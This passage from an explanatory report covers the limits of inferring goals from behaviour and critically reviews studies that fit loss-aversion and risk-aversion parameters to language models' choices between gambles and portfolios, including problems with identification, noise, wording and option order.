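- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what they do.
- The person wants never to do what they do, and always picks the worst action by their own lights.

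The proof is that any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and each absurd explanation needs only the policy and a few more lines of code. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives another that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the opposite of what we think and reliably fails to get it.

The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias would have to record, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

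Critics dispute this step because a policy that comes from a human brain is itself complex, and the shortest program for it might combine the person's real goals with their real biases. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The argument also seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, since one could explain the history of the universe by laws that list every event, yet few people accept that conclusion.

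The first objection is fair, and the conjecture remains unproved. The analogy with physics is less persuasive. Physicists can test a proposed law by its predictions, but an explanation of Alice's behaviour and its reversed version predict the same actions in every situation. They differ only in what they imply would be good for her. An observer could rule out the reversed version by assuming that people usually get more of what they want than chance would give them, but would need many more assumptions about people to rule out every explanation that is almost as absurd.

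Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a modest set of them might be enough. A later essay, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, treats a preference as something an observer attributes to a person in order to satisfy it, not something the observer finds in their behaviour. Monroe made a choice of this kind in the insurance calculations by counting probability weighting as part of what is good for a person.

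### Human biases and artificial agents

The theorems of Skalse and Abate concern functions from rewards to policies, so they apply equally to a person, an animal or a computer program, provided that a reward function can describe its goals. The proof that behaviour rules out no reward function and the symmetry between sets of options that are too large and too small apply just as widely. Whether an observer will make a particular error, however, depends on the agent. Hyperbolic discounting and inattention to dull packaging are findings about people, and the conjecture about the complexity of sensible explanations rests on the messiness of human bias.

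*GRAIL* (2026) considers artificial agents that reach their goals by the shortest path but consistently favour one of several equally short ones. A method that assumed optimal behaviour could not distinguish two goals from the first part of the path, because it gave those steps the same value for both goals. A method that learned the agents' habits from ten demonstrations of each goal could distinguish them, but it needed examples in which the goal was already known.

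*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this idea to reward functions. It proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward on tasks whose rewards are known, then using that relationship to infer the unknown rewards of other tasks. This replaces an assumed formula for the planner with the assumption that an agent errs in similar ways on both kinds of task, which may not hold for tasks as different as playing chess for a prize and choosing lunch.

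Observers can be as uncertain about an AI system's beliefs about the world as they are about its goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour can reveal an agent's world model, which includes both its rewards and its beliefs about how things affect one another. More than one world model usually fits the observed behaviour, so the paper considers which actions remain possible when the environment changes, instead of picking one model and predicting a single action.

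## What do fitted utility functions show about language models?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are convenient subjects for choice experiments. They continue a text, so a researcher can describe two gambles, end with "I choose Option", and record whether A or B comes next. Asking the same question hundreds of times in fresh sessions removes most of the sampling error but not the errors that come from the fitted formula. Estimates of loss aversion differ even more for language models than for people.

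### Loss aversion between 0.01 and 1,000

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models to choose between a coin flip and a sure amount, with sums from 20 pence to 12 pounds. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles from a well-known field experiment, 256 times each. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses.

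| Study | Questions that mix gains and losses | Estimates of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Vollberg | one of three kinds of question | 0.88 to 1.59 (nine models) |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 7 of 35 | 0.01 to 4.00 (seven models) |
| Ge and colleagues | none | 0.01 to 1,000 (seven large models) |

The middle column explains much of the right-hand column. In a question with only losses, λ rescales every value, so λ and the precision parameter μ affect the choice only through their product. A model that answers questions about losses twice as consistently as questions about gains will appear to have a λ of 2. Ge and colleagues point this out and prefer a version of the formula without λ that has separate precision parameters for gains and losses.

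Because none of their questions mixes gains and losses, the two versions are really the same model with different labels: precision over losses in one is μλ in the other. They should therefore give nearly the same utility curve. For the human subjects they gave these results:

| | Separate precisions | One precision and λ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the utility curve | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Weighting parameter γ (1 means no weighting) | 0.79 | 0.13 |
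| Precision over losses ÷ precision over gains | 0.0001 | 66 |
| Mean squared error | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The estimates in the first column imply that people answer questions about losses almost at random, while those in the second imply that people are far more sensitive to losses than to gains. The two descriptions fit about equally well, so six questions are too few to choose between them. Ge and colleagues themselves warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

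A very consistent subject creates a different problem, because very different parameters can predict the same choices. GPT-5.1, one of OpenAI's models, nearly always chose the gamble with the higher average payout. Fitting one version of the formula gave an exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, and fitting the other gave 1.33 and 1.16. Both sets of parameters favour the higher average payout in all three pairs of gambles, as does a straight line with no weighting, so the model's choices can't be used to tell them apart. But a coin flip for $100 is worth about $43.50 under the first set, which implies a cautious chooser, and about $58.70 under the second, which implies a risk seeker.

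### What a fixed noise level does

Wang, Lin and colleagues asked questions that could identify λ, but their choice rule fixes the noise parameter μ at 1, with values measured in dollars raised to a power. In the first of their mixed questions, the safer gamble gives an even chance of winning $25 or losing $4, and the riskier one an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21. Suppose a model has square-root utility, a λ of 1 and no probability weighting, and always takes the safer gamble. With μ at 1, the formula predicts that choice only 74% of the time. Raising λ to 4 increases the prediction to 99%, so the estimate of λ may rise just to match the model's consistency. Writing the amounts in cents would also raise the prediction above 99%, with λ still at 1, because it multiplies every difference in value by ten.

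GPT-5-Mini had a λ of 4.00 and two small models had a λ of 0.01, apparently the highest and lowest values the search allowed. Fixed noise may have contributed to these extremes, but it's impossible to say how much without refitting the model.

The test of fit can also mistake noisy choices for a wrong formula. Wang, Lin and colleagues considered prospect theory unreliable for a model if the average error in predicted choice frequencies was above 0.20, or if the pseudo-R², which measures improvement over random guessing, was below 0.10. Two of the seven models failed on both measures. But if a model takes its preferred option 65% of the time in every question, even the true formula will have a pseudo-R² of only 0.07. The error in predicted frequencies is better evidence of a poor fit, and it was large for the two failing models, at 0.26 and 0.33.

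They also replaced the numbers with phrases such as "highly likely", after finding out what probability each phrase seemed to convey to each model. The estimates of λ shifted a lot. For Mistral-7B, a small model, λ was 0.57 with numbers and between 0.01 and 2.26 with phrases. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it was 1.21 with numbers and between 0.95 and 2.01 with phrases.

The phrases did not always preserve the gambles, so the results do not show that wording alone changed the models' attitude to losses. For Qwen2.5-32B, the phrases that replaced 10% and 90% conveyed about 46% and 97.5%, which the researchers rescaled to 32% and 68% so that they added up to one. The model therefore faced different gambles, and an imperfect formula will usually give different parameters when the questions change.

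### A tie-breaking rule, and a feeling

The λ values in the coin-flip study are more believable, because many of its questions set gains against losses. But they may not measure loss aversion either. Five of the nine models took the coin flip in 94–100% of trials when its average payout was higher than the sure amount, and in at most 10% when it was lower. When the two were equal, most models took the sure amount. Marks and Vollberg attribute part of prospect theory's success to its ability to capture this last pattern.

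A simple rule of choosing the option with the higher average, and the sure thing in a tie, would produce much the same answers. Prospect theory can reproduce this rule's choices in mixed gambles with a λ just above 1 and very little noise. For GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the estimates of λ were between 1.005 and 1.04. Varying the stakes would help to distinguish the two explanations. With linear utility and a λ of 1.01, an even chance of winning or losing £10 is worth minus 5 pence, and the same gamble for £1 is worth minus half a penny. A loss-averse model with a fixed amount of noise should therefore refuse the larger gamble more reliably, while a model that follows the rule should refuse both equally often.

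Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each gain or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They treat the ratings as a way of mapping amounts to words about feelings, not as evidence that models feel anything. When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings rose steeply at first and then barely at all, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. Eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses overall, the opposite of loss aversion. When all the amounts came in one prompt, the two models tested this way gave ratings almost proportional to the money, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98.

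Treating such ratings as utilities gives very different predictions for the two formats. A coin flip for £12 or nothing is worth 38 pence with an exponent of 0.2, close to what these two models showed for separate prompts, and £5.79 with an exponent of 0.95. The models' choices were much closer to the second figure. A formula based on their own ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than one based on money.

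### Does any utility function predict the choices?

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, argue that researchers should check whether a formula predicts a model's choices before interpreting the formula's parameters. They fitted nine families of utility function, including CRRA, CARA and the prospect theory curve, to the choices six small language models made between randomly generated gambles. They then measured how many new choices the best family predicted.

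The best formula predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both had extra training to follow instructions. For the versions without that training, the figures were 70% and 75%. The lowest figure, for a small version of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, was 60%, little better than guessing. Wang, Li and Chen conclude that the models with low scores follow a more complicated pattern.

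Models whose choices a fitted utility function predicts less accurately may be noisier. On any question, the best possible prediction is right only as often as the model gives its more frequent answer. If a model has a stable ranking but picks its preferred option 75% of the time, no formula can predict more than 75% of its choices. Asking each question many times would show this ceiling, and the gap between the ceiling and a formula's accuracy would measure misspecification. Halevy and colleagues divided the misfit of human choices into inconsistency and misspecification for a similar reason.

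The basic set-up also weights each utility by its stated probability, so a model that consistently overweighted long shots could score badly under most of the nine formulas. And a good score does not identify a single curve, as the two sets of parameters for GPT-5.1 show.

The six models differed much less on a standard 13-question risk questionnaire used in financial planning, where all of them showed average risk tolerance under a neutral prompt. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be aggressive raised its score from 23 to 45, and telling it to be cautious lowered the score to 16. The gambles therefore measured, at most, a default that a one-sentence instruction could override.

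### Reading the scores directly

With people, the logit rule is an assumption about invisible mistakes. With a language model it describes how the program works. Before producing each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a score u for every token it knows. It then draws one at random, with probability

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the temperature, which the user can often set. This is the logit rule from the start of this report, with 1/τ in place of μ.

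Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this fact to estimate risk aversion in 12 models. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster read the letters' scores directly for the seven models whose developers publish the full program. They had to estimate choice probabilities for the five commercial models from repeated answers, as in an experiment with people.

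Reading the scores eliminates sampling error and the need to guess the shape of the noise that the random draw adds. But the logit rule holds within a single prompt and doesn't determine how the scores in one prompt relate to those in another. Any positive probabilities fit the rule, since their logarithms can serve as the scores. Suppose a model picks portfolio A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 99% of the time. The score gap is log 99, or about 4.6, in all three questions. If scores were utilities on a fixed scale, the gap between A and C would be the sum of the other two, or about 9.2.

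To get from scores to risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assume a quadratic utility function. If m is the expected return in percent and s the standard deviation, a portfolio is worth

V = m − b(m² + s²)

and the score gap between two portfolios is κ(V_A − V_B). The parameter b measures risk aversion, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the scores respond to value. Both come from a regression of the score gaps on the differences in m and in m² + s². Because V is a straight-line function of b, the formula avoids the problem that Apesteguia and Ballester found, in which two levels of risk aversion imply the same choice probability.

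Quadratic utility has known drawbacks. It implies that absolute risk aversion rises with the return, whereas in people it seems to fall as amounts grow. It also assumes that κ is the same in every question, but κ rose by 7–47%, depending on the model, when Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected questions with random ones from the same range. The estimates of b changed by at most 12%, however, so risk aversion passed the reweighting check described early in this report, at least over that range of portfolios.

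All 12 models came out risk averse. The estimates depended heavily on wording, though. These are the values of b, in thousandths, for the standard prompt, a compact list of the same numbers, and a version with slightly different verbs and nouns:

| Model | Standard | Compact | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
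| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Consider a choice between a portfolio with a 4% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. The formula gives the safer one a higher utility if b is above 6.8 thousandths. The last three models in the table should therefore prefer the safer portfolio with the standard prompt, but all seven should prefer the riskier one with either of the other prompts. Different companies' models do differ for a given prompt, as the researchers emphasize, but changing the prompt can matter at least as much.

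### Swapped labels and useless alternatives

Buchanan and Foster also ran tests that don't depend on the quadratic formula. Every model gave the higher score to a portfolio that had both a higher return and less risk. Preferences were rarely circular, with 86% to 100% of triples consistent. The models did much worse on two other tests.

One test offered two identical portfolios labeled A and B. Its consistency index is twice the less likely label's share of their combined probability, so a perfect chooser, which splits the probability evenly, scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.84. Qwen 3 (8B) scored 0.014, so one label got more than 99% of the combined probability.

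A preference for a label is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it also affected choices between different portfolios. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both respects. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% where the formula valued the portfolios equally. The researchers averaged the score gaps over the two orders to get a usable estimate of b, but someone who asks for advice will see the options in only one order.

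The other test added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. Under the logit rule with fixed utilities, this should not change the odds between the originals. Here the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B), which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

Llama looks much more stable than Gemma on this index because its choices barely respond to anything. Its κ is 0.039, compared with 1.48 for Gemma. Dividing the change in log odds by κ converts it into percentage points of expected return. By that rough measure, the useless third option shifted the comparison by about 4.2 points for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma, which makes Gemma the more stable model. The index therefore penalizes models that choose decisively.

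### Can the method recover a known preference?

With human subjects, nobody knows the true preference, so an analyst can test an estimator only on simulated people. A language model allows something in between. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) until its score gaps matched the quadratic formula with a preset b, then estimated b from questions it had not seen in training:

| | Nearly risk neutral | More risk averse |
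|---|---|---|
| Preset b | 0.000100 | 0.004500 |
| Estimated b | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |

Buchanan and Foster's estimates are about 4 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors away from the preset values, so neither preset value lies within its 95% confidence interval, although they report that both do. The errors are tiny in practice, since for two portfolios whose values of m² + s² differ by 1,000, they amount to 0.013 and 0.06 percentage points of return.

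So the method works when the formula is right. The test cannot show what happens when it is wrong, because the researchers used the same quadratic formula to train the model and to measure the result. Imagine training a model to value portfolios at m − 0.2s instead, so that each extra 5 points of standard deviation require one more point of return. This model would be indifferent between the two portfolios in each row below, and an analyst would calculate these values of b:

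| Portfolio 1 (return, standard deviation) | Portfolio 2 | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | 7%, 20% | 0.0062 |
| 11%, 40% | 13%, 50% | 0.0021 |

The preference is perfectly stable and the scores contain no sampling error, yet measured risk aversion differs by a factor of three.

Wang, Li and Chen nearly provided the missing test. They trained six models to imitate choices generated by preset CRRA, CARA and prospect-theory functions. With the better of two training methods, the models matched the target function's choices on 85–98% of new questions. Giving the models up to 40 example choices in the prompt, without retraining, did not work. But they measured only agreement with the target's choices and did not re-estimate the parameters. A useful next step would be to fit a CARA-trained model with CRRA, or with the quadratic formula, and measure the error in the estimate.

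Even when b is estimated correctly from choices between two options, a model can choose inconsistently, and the same preference may not govern its choices among three. In an earlier version of their training, Buchanan and Foster mainly targeted the score gaps. The estimates of b already matched the presets, but the index for the useless third option was only 0.59 for the more risk-averse model and 0.36 for the other. These rose to 0.80 and 0.95 after they added training that explicitly rewarded ignoring such options.

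### Utilities for more than money

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, extended the approach from gambles to outcomes described in words, such as events in the world. They fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average, and found that larger language models made more coherent choices. For choices between money now and money later, a hyperbolic discount function fit OpenAI's GPT-4o better than an exponential one. As with people, this result could come from ignoring the curvature of utility. Other choices between dated payments would help to reveal that curvature.

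Critics have focused on the use of forced choices. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such results depend on details of presentation, including whether a model may give a neutral answer. A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to name one, so anything that shifts its scores, such as the label effects described above, will affect the fitted utilities.

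### No stable preference, or the wrong formula?

When prospect theory fits a language model's choices badly, the model may have no stable preference, as Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest for their worst cases, or it may have a stable preference that prospect theory doesn't describe. Either would produce a bad fit, so the fit can't show which is true.

The wrong formula can easily make a stable rule look like noise. For example, a model that always picks the first option is perfectly predictable. But if the experimenter presents each pair in both orders and the formula has no term for position, the model appears to choose each gamble half the time, and the fitted precision is close to zero. Ge and colleagues estimated a precision of 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, for GPT-4.1 over losses, and interpreted it as random choice. Since they also found that models of this kind react strongly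 to the order of the options, part of the apparent randomness could be position bias.

The tests that need no utility formula are more informative, and they do reveal instability. Whatever the shape of the utility curve, a preference between two portfolios should stay the same when the labels change, the sentence structure changes or a useless third option is added. Several models failed all three tests. A better curve over returns and risks cannot explain these failures, because the returns and risks stayed the same. A formula could add terms for position and wording, but these would describe how the model answers rather than what it prefers.

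The instability has limits, though. The same models always recognized a portfolio that was better in every respect, and their rankings were largely transitive. Their preferences seem best described as coarse. The models rank options reliably when the difference is large, but when it is small, the ranking depends on how the options are presented. Reporting b to four decimal places therefore overstates how precise these preferences are.

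Models that reason before answering may behave differently. Ge and colleagues found that models trained for mathematical reasoning were barely affected by the order of the options or by whether a question mentioned gains or losses, and mostly chose the option with the higher average payout. When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities, the largest model's choices changed only moderately, while those of conversational models changed a great deal. Asking for reasoning is not enough, however. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain themselves before answering, the position of the options affected all four more strongly, and some estimates of b rose while others fell.

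For a model like GPT-5.1, the poor estimates come mainly from the questions. Its choices were stable, but none of the three pairs could show how its utility curve bends. Two more questions would work much better. One offers a choice between a sure $46 and a coin flip for $100, and the other offers a choice between a sure $55 and the same coin flip. The cautious curve fitted to GPT-5.1 predicts that it will take the sure amount both times, while the risk-seeking curve predicts that it will take the coin flip both times. A model that maximizes the average payout would choose the coin flip over $46 but take the sure $55.
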